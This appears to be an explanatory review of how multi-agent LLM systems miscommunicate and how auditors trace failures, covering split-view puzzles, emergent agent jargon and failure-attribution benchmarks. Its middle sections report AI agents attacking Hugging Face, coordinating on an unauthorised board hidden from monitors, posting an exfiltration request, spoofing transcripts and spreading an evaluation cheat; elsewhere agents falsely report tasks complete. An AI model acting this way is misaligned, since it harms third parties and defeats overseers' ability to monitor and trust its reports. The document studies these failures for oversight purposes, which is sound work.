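The experts agreed least about grounding, the stage closest to hallucinated coordination, because spotting every invented value in a long chain of reasoning is hard. The judge agreed with the experts' majority label more than the experts agreed with each other. Its labels were least reliable for re-derivation.

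The paper's definition of grounding is also too lenient for an audit. In the street-map case, if Agent 2 falsely reports a wall and Agent 1 repeats the claim, Agent 1's claim counts as grounded because an agent stated it. The auditor also has to check the statement against the observation behind it, which in this case is Agent 2's map.

Two copies of gpt-4o-mini failed at querying in a logic puzzle where each held six clues about four houses. Over seven messages they took turns announcing a clue and drawing conclusions, but neither asked the other for anything. They got one of twelve details right. In a maze run that failed at integration, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed a first step to the right and the other repeated it. The first agreed and asked what its partner could see after the move, but the partner replied by ending the conversation. They submitted the one step they had agreed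 on as the whole route.

Only some of these failures are hallucinated coordination. The agents in the logic puzzle mostly failed to exchange what they needed. The tax includes points lost for any reason, and the paper does not separate out those lost to hallucinated coordination.

The agents missed at least two of the stages in 67 percent of failed conversations and all four in 22 percent. Among failures that lacked integration or re-derivation, two thirds lacked both. If a pair never writes down a joint picture, the receiving agent has little to check. The judge found nothing missing in 13 percent of failures, so the scheme does not explain them.

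### What extra instructions repaired

Because the stages overlap, the labels can't show which missing stage caused a failure. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompt:

- Name the source of every value, either "my view" or the partner's message, and mark anything else as assumed. Assumed values may not appear in the final answer.
- Ask one specific question in your second message, and treat the fact as unknown if your partner can't answer.
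- Before proposing a final answer, list the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- Before either agent ends the conversation, the other must show its own recalculation. "I agree" does not count.

They ran the agents with all four instructions, then left out one at a time. The table gives the percentage of the original tax that each version recovered, with 95 percent margins for the overall figure:

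| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27 | 41 | 53 | 38 ± 14 |
| Without grounding | 37 | −2 | 46 | 28 ± 15 |
| Without querying | 12 | 18 | 28 | 18 ± 13 |
| Without integration | 30 | 28 | 55 | 36 ± 14 |
| Without re-derivation | 2 | 3 | 29 | 10 ± 13 |

All four instructions together raised the score by about 0.08 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weak point is re-derivation for spatial tasks, grounding for relational tasks and querying for constraint tasks. The margins for individual task families are too wide to support this division. On relational tasks, for example, leaving out re-derivation reduced performance nearly as much as leaving out grounding, and both figures have margins of 25 points or more.

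The overall column is more informative. Integration was the best single predictor of the tax across the original conversations, but removing the instruction to integrate changed almost nothing. Removing the instruction to recalculate eliminated most of the benefit. Writing down a joint picture may therefore be a sign that a conversation is going well, while an independent check by the receiving agent improves the result.

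The size of the effect is less certain. Sun and colleagues report a smaller rise in score, from 0.402 to 0.439, in a comparison of conversation length over 31 tasks. The starting score is well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all eleven models, so the test probably used weaker models. With the instructions, the agents took fewer turns but wrote 43 percent more text.

Sun and colleagues argue that the cause must lie in how the agents converse, because a change of prompt could not fix a lack of reasoning ability. This argument is slightly too strong, since telling a model to check its work can also improve its reasoning when it works alone, as the review did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The solo run with both partial views is better evidence for their conclusion.

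### Household robots that confirm each other's mistakes

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studied agents that could succeed without talking, which was impossible in the puzzles. A four-legged robot and a humanoid shared a simulated house and carried out chores such as moving objects between rooms. They started in different rooms, and each could see only part of the house. Only the humanoid could clean things, fill them or switch them on.

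The researchers compared silent pairs with pairs that could send messages. In one version, a message took up a turn in which the agent could have acted. In another, messages were free. Each version had a second variant with a prompt that encouraged more messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

| Condition | Completed the whole task | Both chose the same action on the same target | Messages per task |
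|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Messages take a turn | 53% | 2% | 4 |
| Messages take a turn, encouraged | 47% | 0% | 4 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13 |
| Messages are free, encouraged | 39% | 1% | 19 |

Messages almost eliminated duplicated effort, but the agents finished fewer tasks. When sending a message used up a turn, success also fell with the two other models, by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The duplicated effort may have protected against false reports, because if both agents try to fetch the same kettle, a false report from one can't stop the other.

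In one episode, both agents came to accept such a report. Their task was to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them on a chair in the dining room. In its first message, the robot reported that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle. The humanoid then confirmed the move, just as the robot wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was. The humanoid insisted that this part of the task was complete, and the robot accepted this. They gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid finally reported placing the kettle on the chair.

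The pair scored zero on this task, while a silent pair completed 83 percent of it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür state that the simulator never contained a kettle, which is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's score. An auditor could still catch the first false report without the simulator, because the robot's second message contradicts it. In several other episodes, one agent reported part of the work as complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped too early, whereas silent pairs kept working and finished.

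The researchers checked which agents had seen each object or place that a message mentioned by its exact simulator name. When sending a message used up a turn, neither agent had seen 337 of the 511 things mentioned (66 percent). Across conditions, the figure ranged from 60 to 69 percent. Only 12 percent of mentions told the receiver about something that the sender alone had seen.

These figures probably overstate how much the agents invented. The researchers describe the unseen items as "hallucinated or forecasted", so the count includes an agent's plans for a lamp that its instructions name but no one has found yet. Even the paper's example of a successful conversation contains mentions of unseen items.

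A similar reservation applies to their measure of shared beliefs. They count agent *i* as believing in everything it has seen, $V_i$, and everything its partner has mentioned to it, $R_i$:

$$B_i = V_i \cup R_i$$

They then divide the number of things both agents believe in by the number that at least one believes in. When sending a message took a turn, the mentions lowered this overlap by 0.15. When the researchers left out things neither agent had seen, the remaining mentions raised it by 0.19. They conclude that invented content cancels the benefit of talking. But under the formula, an invented kettle at first enters only the receiver's beliefs, so it counts as a divergence. If the receiver mentions the kettle in a reply, it enters the sender's beliefs too and counts as overlap. The measure therefore counts a shared false belief the same as a shared true one, although the problem in the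 kettle episode was that both agents came to act on the same false belief.

The sample size is also unclear. The researchers say they compared the conditions on 80 tasks, but the success rates they give do not correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 80. All five rates would fit a sample of 51.

### How far these results carry over

Split-view puzzles are artificial, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Many of their tasks are versions of practical problems, such as scheduling meetings and routing warehouse robots, but a sensible developer would usually give one agent all the information. The tax matters most when practical circumstances force the information to be split, for example because two companies each hold part of it or because there is too much for one agent to take in.

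CooperBench is closer to ordinary work, with 652 tasks drawn from twelve open-source code libraries. Each agent has to add a feature that may conflict with its partner's. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Letting agents send messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

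Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other proceeded as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not verify. The remaining 26 percent were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. These runs provide better evidence than the puzzles do that hallucinated coordination occurs in realistic work. The experiment was still partly artificial, because neither agent could inspect the other's code until the end, while human programmers can usually look at a colleague's branch.

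The two studies differ on whether questions are a good sign. In the puzzles, successful pairs asked for facts more often. In CooperBench, the runs without clashes had about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 in the runs with clashes, and Khatua and colleagues treat questions as a sign of trouble. The tasks may explain the difference. A puzzle agent can't see half of the facts and has to get them from its partner, whereas both coding agents start with the same program and mainly need to know what the other intends to do.

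The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The household study used models from 2024, and none of the eleven models in the tax experiment is among the strongest available in autumn 2026. The tax may well be smaller for newer models, given how little GPT-5 lost compared with the weakest ones. These puzzles could hardly measure any improvement, because GPT-5 already scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs.

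## Shared jargon and message volume in large, long-running groups

The pairs in the collaboration-tax experiment stopped after at most fifty exchanges. Agents that work together for days or weeks have time to develop their own vocabulary, and an auditor may then be unable to follow their log even if it is complete and in plain text.

### How a readable record becomes hard to read

Suppose the shop has twenty purchasing agents that share a message board. On Monday, one of them posts, "The supplier will keep 40 lamps for us until Friday, and we can cancel for free. I'll call this a soft Friday." By Wednesday, other agents write "soft Friday on the kettles, 15". A week later, a message reads "SF lamps 40, SF kettles 15, roll both", where "roll" means to extend the arrangement by a week.

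Shared jargon can develop without anyone planning it. An agent is likely to reuse a phrase that occurs several times in its context, and once it posts a message containing the phrase, the phrase enters other agents' contexts too. The definition, however, appears only once, and the software may later cut the post that contains it from an agent's context while newer posts keep repeating the phrase.

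An agent that joins on Thursday sees the phrase only in use and has to infer its meaning. It may conclude that a soft Friday also fixes the price, and its messages will look just like everyone else's. An auditor who starts reading in the second week has much the same problem, but can search the log for Monday's post. That post shows only what the phrase meant to the agent that coined it, so the auditor still has to check what later agents did when they used it.

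### Emergence's eight worlds

Emergence, an AI lab in New York, reported this kind of drift in September 2026. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet that studied the lab's full report, describes eight simulated worlds that each began with ten agents. Seven worlds ran on models from a single developer and the eighth mixed them. In most worlds, the agents spent 16 days managing resources, building tools, talking and voting.

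SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post, reports that the study used more than 850,000 model calls and close to fifty billion tokens, or nearly 59,000 tokens per call. Much of that text was presumably earlier history that the software fed back in, which is how a phrase from one day can reach an agent the next.

Nobody had asked the agents to invent expressions. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said that individual agents came up with them and others then adopted them. The two accounts explain some of them as follows:

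| Expression | Where it appeared | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "cold hands" | Claude world | independent reviewers |
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral world | past actions stay on record and affect how others judge an agent |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek world | a program that builds tools for the others |
| "clean null" | OpenAI world | a verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence |
| "cold read" | mixed world | a check by someone with no stake in the result |

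The agents in the Mistral world used the ledger phrase almost 5,000 times. A Claude agent wrote about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which probably meant that a piece of work had become more accurate after three independent reviews.

In the study, language models rated 40 percent of the messages in the Gemini world as unintelligible, 35 percent in the OpenAI world and 30 percent in the Claude world. The models were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The figures therefore don't show how many messages people tried and failed to understand.

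SmarterArticles gives higher shares of about 55, 50 and over 40 percent for the first days of the runs, and attributes the ratings to human reviewers. The Insider's reading of the full report contradicts that attribution. The higher shares may cover a shorter period, but if the share peaked in the first days, The Insider's summary that the messages became harder to read over time is too simple.

Frequent use of a coined phrase doesn't always coincide with unreadable messages either. According to SmarterArticles, the Mistral agents' messages remained broadly readable even though the agents repeated the ledger phrase thousands of times. The phrase is peculiar, but its words give a fair idea of its meaning.

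In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied the spread of conventions for twenty years, points out that the report is a preprint and that Emergence ran each world only once. A second Gemini world might have been more readable than a second Claude world, so the order of the three shares is weak evidence about the models. When SmarterArticles published its post in late September, Emergence had not released the transcripts that outsiders would need to check the ratings.

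### What human readers would add

The rating models had to predict what an observer could do. The researchers could test this directly by asking human readers to put a message into plain words, then comparing the result with how the agents used the same terms elsewhere.

A model may predict that a message is unintelligible when an experienced engineer would understand it at once. It may also misread a message and rate it as clear.

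Even a small human sample could correct the automated figure. Suppose the rating model marks 35 percent of messages as unintelligible, and people then try to paraphrase 100 of the marked messages and 100 of the others. They fail on 60 of the marked messages and on 10 of the others. The estimated share that people can't understand is

$$0.35 \times 0.60 + 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.275$$

or 27.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the method would work on any log of this kind.

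Giving people different amounts of context could also show how much it helps them understand a message. Some would see only the message, others would also see the fifty messages before it, and others would see the message with a list of terms and their meanings. If the list makes most messages clear, the agents were using a learnable jargon. If it doesn't, some messages may not have had a definite meaning. Baronchelli says that some of the Emergence messages used technical jargon without a clear referent, and a glossary would not help with those.

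### Professional jargon, compression or an oversight problem

People who work together closely also develop expressions that outsiders can't follow. *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* (Reagans, Burt and Liu, 2026) describes team jargon as a natural consequence of sustained, knowledge-intensive work. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the Emergence messages to James Joyce's prose and to professional jargon, which insiders understand but which excludes others.

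Baronchelli's research suggests that a group can develop a shared vocabulary without a leader. In a model called the Naming Game, simple agents meet in pairs and propose names for an object. If the listener doesn't know the speaker's word, it adds the word to its list, and if it already knows the word, both agents drop all their other words. After many meetings, the whole population can end up with one word, even though each agent sees only its current partner.

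In a 2015 experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola, pairs of people earned a reward if they gave a face the same name. When anyone could be paired with anyone, one name took over the group, but in more restricted networks, local names could survive. A later experiment with language models also produced shared conventions, and Quadir reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that these were prone to tipping points. Restricted networks are harder to audit because a glossary compiled from one part of a large system may be wrong for another.

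Niall Curry, an academic quoted in the ČT24 news report *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, suggests that agents may also use short expressions to communicate more efficiently and save computing power.

*GlossoGen* (2026) tests this more directly. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) identifies its researchers as a team under Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby. The team gave agents a joint task in which each character of a message used up one second. Some groups had a budget of 2,000 seconds and others 150, enough for about 25 English words. The team ran ten groups per setting for 15 rounds each, with and without a postmortem.

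To measure how far the messages strayed from English, they calculated the perplexity of each message under GPT-2, an older language model trained on English text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Messages that look less like English have higher perplexity.

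Agents with plenty of time did not need to depart from English. Under the tight budget, the most successful groups wrote messages that the researchers think most people could not understand without significant time and context. The researchers say the messages went beyond abbreviation and showed a systematic language.

Pressure to keep messages short can therefore make them unreadable, but it may not explain the Emergence worlds. Baronchelli notes that nobody rewarded those agents for inventing expressions, and some of the expressions don't shorten messages. The sentence about three cold hands has thirteen words, while the plain version, "three independent reviews improved the paper", has six. Perplexity would also miss part of the problem, because "the ledger remembers" is ordinary English that a newcomer could read without knowing what it meant to the group.

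Nitta is concerned about oversight and argues that observing agents is not the same as understanding them. This can be true whether the jargon arose from habit or from a need to save characters. A hospital auditor who doesn't understand an abbreviation can look it up or ask a doctor, but an agent's expression may be defined only in a message from nine days ago. The auditor could ask the agent, but its model would answer from whatever is in its context now, and the answer could be plausible but made up.

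Jargon is not evidence that agents are concealing anything, and Emergence makes the same point in its own report. Some coverage implied secrecy, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

### Reading 70,000 messages

A large group can also write more than anyone has time to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says that agents are meant to be isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings. These agents had access to Artifactory, a service from which models can install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already been using it to communicate in May. A log of the channels OpenAI set up for agents would not have included these messages.

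METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. It counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per item.

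The investigators used AI models to help, and one of them writes in a post archived by The Code that they had no strong reason to think these models would undermine the work. The investigator claims "some understanding" of the events and a fairly good aggregate understanding of how the agents reasoned on some important topics, such as helping other agents. An aggregate understanding can show that many agents reasoned in a certain way without showing what a particular message meant to the agent that read it.

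Reading a random sample would have the same limitation. Suppose ten of the 70,000 items explain an important term, and an auditor reads 1,000 items at random. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1{,}000}{70{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.13$$

A sample of that size would give a good estimate of how common the term was, but it probably wouldn't include the definition. Searching for the term's earliest use would be quicker, if that use is in the record.

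Agents on the Hugging Face board may have coined some of their terms before the period that investigators were asked to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods began weeks after agents had started to communicate through Artifactory.

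A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that US accident investigators have. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly notes.

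Some of the record was also unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, says that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, meaning that they did not faithfully record what an agent had done. Baronchelli adds that agents on the board encountered impersonation, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The name on a message therefore did not establish who had sent it.

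### What one message leaves open

One agent's message on the board left much for readers to infer: "please_HOLD_swarm_I_prepare_safe_exfil_reply_zz_MAILBOX_JAN183411". According to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, OpenAI took this as a request for everyone to pause while the sender prepared a way to copy data out, and to reply to JAN183411's mailbox.

The translation is plausible. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the security term for taking data out of a system, and "hold" seems to mean waiting here, though it could mean reserving stock in the shop's request to its supplier. But the translation leaves out "safe", which might mean that the method would not damage the data or would not disturb the other agents' work. It also doesn't explain "zz". A reader who saw only the translation would miss these questions, so an auditor should keep the original next to it.

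Baronchelli reports that words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP" acquired practical force on the board. To test this for a single message, an auditor would have to find out which agents read "HOLD" and whether they then paused. This is difficult on a message board because any of the other 1,199 agents could have read a given post, so 70,000 posts allow for about 84 million pairs of post and reader. Unless the software records each time an agent opens a post, the auditor has to infer who read it from what the agents wrote and did next.

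The investigators could also read the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Baronchelli recounts that some agents recognised that the project was wrong and outside their assigned task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful. Their posts alone might have shown only that they joined. A chain of thought is better evidence than posts of how an agent interpreted a request, although it may not fully explain what the agent did.

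OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' improvised message board before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They may have misjudged what the messages meant, or understood them and considered the risk acceptable. In either case, detecting the exchange was not enough to foresee its consequences.

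### Whether a cheat spread or several agents found it

When many agents in a long record make the same mistake, some may have made it independently and others may have copied it from an earlier agent. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, writes that the agents in the Hugging Face case developed a universal way to cheat on their evaluation within four hours. With 1,200 agents working on similar problems, some could have discovered a cheat independently and others could have read about it on the board.

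In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers separated these possibilities by deciding who could see whom. They planted one cheating agent in networks of 256. In the clustered networks, agents occupied a grid of 16 by 16 positions that wrapped around at the edges, and each had six neighbours. If a cheat moves only from neighbour to neighbour, then after *k* steps it can have reached at most

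$$1 + 3k(k+1)$$

agents, counting the first one. That makes 7 after one step, 19 after two and 37 after three, until the pattern meets itself around the edges. An agent that cheats outside this area can't have copied its neighbours.

Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. The researchers tested whether large teams encourage cheating and whether agents cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. They used teams of 7 or 256, with 160 agents in each condition. The agents began with either an empty record or a record of six honest agents whose code had failed a faulty test. A company's log normally has no such comparison, so an auditor who finds fifty cheating agents in it can't tell from the order of events how many had learned from the others.

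The same researchers studied whether cheating carries over to a new problem. In one experiment, an agent saw either an accepted cheat or an empty record, worked on a first problem, and wrote notes. A fresh agent then solved a second problem with only those notes. If a cheat passes through the notes, an auditor who inspects only the second agent's conversation will see the cheating but not the example behind it.

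Google DeepMind's case study of September 2026 covered 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures. A cheat spread among them too, but other agents reported it, and the researchers argue for giving agents channels that people monitor. The Hugging Face case partly supports that argument, since agents without an authorised channel improvised one inside a package service. A monitored channel gives staff a place to look, but agents may still use other channels. The alert of 27 June shows that staff also need to judge correctly what they find.

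### When posts only resemble a conversation

A high message count can also suggest more communication than took place. Moltbook, a message board for AI agents, went viral in February 2026. According to The Indian Express, its most popular threads are highly technical and cover subjects such as software bugs and permissions. One agent replied "This is a heavy truth, baby" to another agent's dense September post about the risks of fetching a skill by name while a program is running.

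A log would record this as a post and a reply, but the reply would suit almost any post. The second agent could have written it without understanding the first message, and it asks for nothing. Popular threads aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how typical such replies are.

The same article describes an online dinner party for 14 agents whose owners were dining together in New York. The host agent asked the others to introduce themselves and state an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of help). Some agents misunderstood and asked a question instead, but they were at least responding to the word "ask", and the Moltbook reply doesn't show even that much. An agent called Rhea offered to interview other bots on a podcast and told them to say so if their owners were interested. If another agent had accepted and Rhea had followed up, an auditor would have had evidence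 that the exchange had a consequence.

To estimate how much of a busy board is real exchange, an auditor could sample replies and have each agent reply again with a different post in place of the original. If the agent still calls the new post "a heavy truth", its reply didn't depend on what the first agent wrote. The auditor would need access to the replying agents, which belong to many different owners on a public board.

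## Finding the message that caused a failure

Rerunning an agent with a different post helps only if the auditor already suspects a particular post. After most failures, the auditor has a long trace and a wrong result, and must first work out what kind of failure it was and where it began.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used list of failure types. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by having six experts read about 150 traces from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of expected faults, described what they saw, compared their descriptions across systems, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new.

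Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, Cohen's kappa had reached 0.88. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because the annotators had just negotiated the definitions with each other. Kappa was 0.79 in a further round on two systems that had not been used to compile the list, which is a better guide to how well the definitions work on new material.

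The version of October 2025 covers 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its 14 failure modes fall into three categories: system design (about 44 percent of failures), misalignment between agents (32 percent) and task verification (24 percent). The percentages for the 14 modes add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the faults found, not shares of runs. Misalignment between agents has six modes:

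| Failure mode | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose progress | 2.2% |
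| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent fails to pass on something that others need | 0.85% |

The most common of the six types of failure in this category is an agent acting against its own reasoning. This is arguably not a communication failure, because it can happen without any other agent. Without it, the category accounts for about 19 percent of failures.

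Information withholding looks rare, but it is also hard to detect, because a reader has to know what the silent agent knew. In one example, an agent that handled a phone service did not tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. The researchers label this withholding, although the supervisor's part would fit "failure to ask for clarification" equally well.

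Cemri and colleagues observed these failures among agents that ran in the same framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language. They conclude that standard message formats such as MCP and A2A will not be enough, because the agents fail to work out what other agents need to know.

Anyone who quotes the percentages should check which version they come from. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives 36.94 percent for misalignment between agents, a figure from an earlier analysis of about 200 traces. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they changed between versions. Most of the traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

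The list may also fit the shop and its supplier less well than it fits agents in one system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. This seems too strong, since the supplier agent can still lose part of its own history when its context window fills up. The paper also lists failures that MAST lacks, such as a capability that the other agents never discover.

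### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution uses the trace of a failed run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure, so a developer can tell which message to correct. Knowing that an agent withheld information, or at which of the four stages found by Sun and colleagues the conversation broke down, is not enough to identify that message.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating this task. They published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their definition of "decisive" is counterfactual. Let $\tau$ be a failed run, and let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *i* had acted correctly. $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A wrong step is decisive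 if correcting it would have saved the run. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

The responsible agent $a^*$ is the one that acted at step $i^*$. Researchers score a method on *N* failed runs by how often its answers $\hat a$ and $\hat i$ match the experts' labels:

$$\text{agent accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = a^*_k], \qquad \text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat i_k = i^*_k]$$

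The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

A method can get the agent right and the step wrong. Suppose the shop needs 30 lamps by Friday, and three of its agents exchange five messages:

| Step | Sender | What the message conveys | What the sender had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | A request for the number of lamps in stock | The manager's instructions |
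| 2 | Stock agent | 20 lamps are in stock | A database entry showing 10 |
| 3 | Coordinator | A request to check that figure again | The figure of 20 |
| 4 | Stock agent | The figure of 20 is confirmed | Its own earlier message |
| 5 | Buyer agent | An order for 10 lamps has gone out | The confirmed figure of 20 |

On Friday the shop has 20 lamps instead of 30. If the stock agent had reported 10 lamps at step 2, the buyer agent would have ordered 20 and the shop would have had enough. A correct answer at step 4 would also have prevented the shortage, but the error at step 2 is the decisive one because it comes first.

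A method that identifies the stock agent's message at step 4 as the cause scores 1 for the agent and 0 for the step. A developer who relied on this result might improve how the agent repeats a check but leave the misread database entry unexplained. Choosing one of the five steps at random would identify the right agent 40 percent of the time, because the stock agent sent two of the messages, but the right step only 20 percent of the time.

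### Three ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once and identifies the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the second, it reads the trace step by step and checks after each message whether the decisive error has just occurred. In the third, it picks the half of the trace that contains the error, and the software repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

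For a trace of 32 equally long messages, a model that reads everything at once reads 32 messages. If it goes step by step and rereads the earlier messages each time, it reads up to 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528. If it repeatedly halves the trace and sees only the part still in question, it reads 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62.

Halving takes little compute, but one wrong answer eliminates the part of the trace that contains the error. If the model answers each of the five questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finds the right step in only about 33 percent of cases ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Going step by step has a different weakness, because the model has to judge a mistake before it can see whether another agent corrects it.

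In these first tests on Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' best results were 53.5 percent accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 percent in identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models identified the agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when they read the log one step at a time. The reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

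### Results from 2026

Newer models do considerably better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five of them directly, without special tools. Who&When has short runs, with about 9 steps on average, from automatically assembled teams, and long runs, with about 29, from a team that people designed. The accuracies in percent were:

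| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

All the percentages for long runs are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used 28 long runs. If so, Opus 4.8 found only one more decisive step than Opus 5, which is too small a difference to rank them. With the same kind of prompt, the five large models found between 7 and 11 of the 28 steps, and the best small open model found 3. That gap seems larger than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they write that the large models only modestly outperform much smaller open ones on long runs. Who&When has been public since 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen it in training.

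*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 newly collected failed runs from three systems. One assembles a team for each task, one has a fixed team, and the third is a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. The judge had the correct answer to each task and could look up parts of the trace as needed. It found the responsible component in 65.9 percent of runs and the decisive step in 30.3 percent. These figures apparently come from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

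Among the simpler methods tested on TraceElephant, reading the whole trace at once did best, identifying the responsible agent in 62 percent of cases and the step that caused the failure in 28 percent. Repeatedly halving the trace did worst, at 39 and 13 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompts became too long for the model to use well.

Other researchers have tried to improve the search by following information through the trace. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds that the two U.S. presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer to its source would lead an auditor to the program, which worked correctly, rather than to the agent that misread its result.

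BLADE therefore examines the use of information in three stages:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. BLADE keeps at most two sources per step, each with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. For each source, the model chooses one of nine labels for how the step used it. Four of them describe a possible new error: accepting a claim without checking it, applying information that does not fit, misinterpreting the source, and making a faulty correction. Other labels cover faithful use, passing on an existing error, and repairing one.
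3. The model reads the whole trace together with these findings and names the decisive step. It may still choose a step that the earlier stages did not flag.

The researchers tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs, including some in which other researchers had planted the error. It was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate at finding the decisive step than reading everything at once. Knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results by itself, but adding the findings about how agents used the information improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. All the methods in this comparison ran on Jev, a model that gives probabilities for fixed options, so the results support the method but don't show whether BLADE on Jev is better than asking a stronger model directly.

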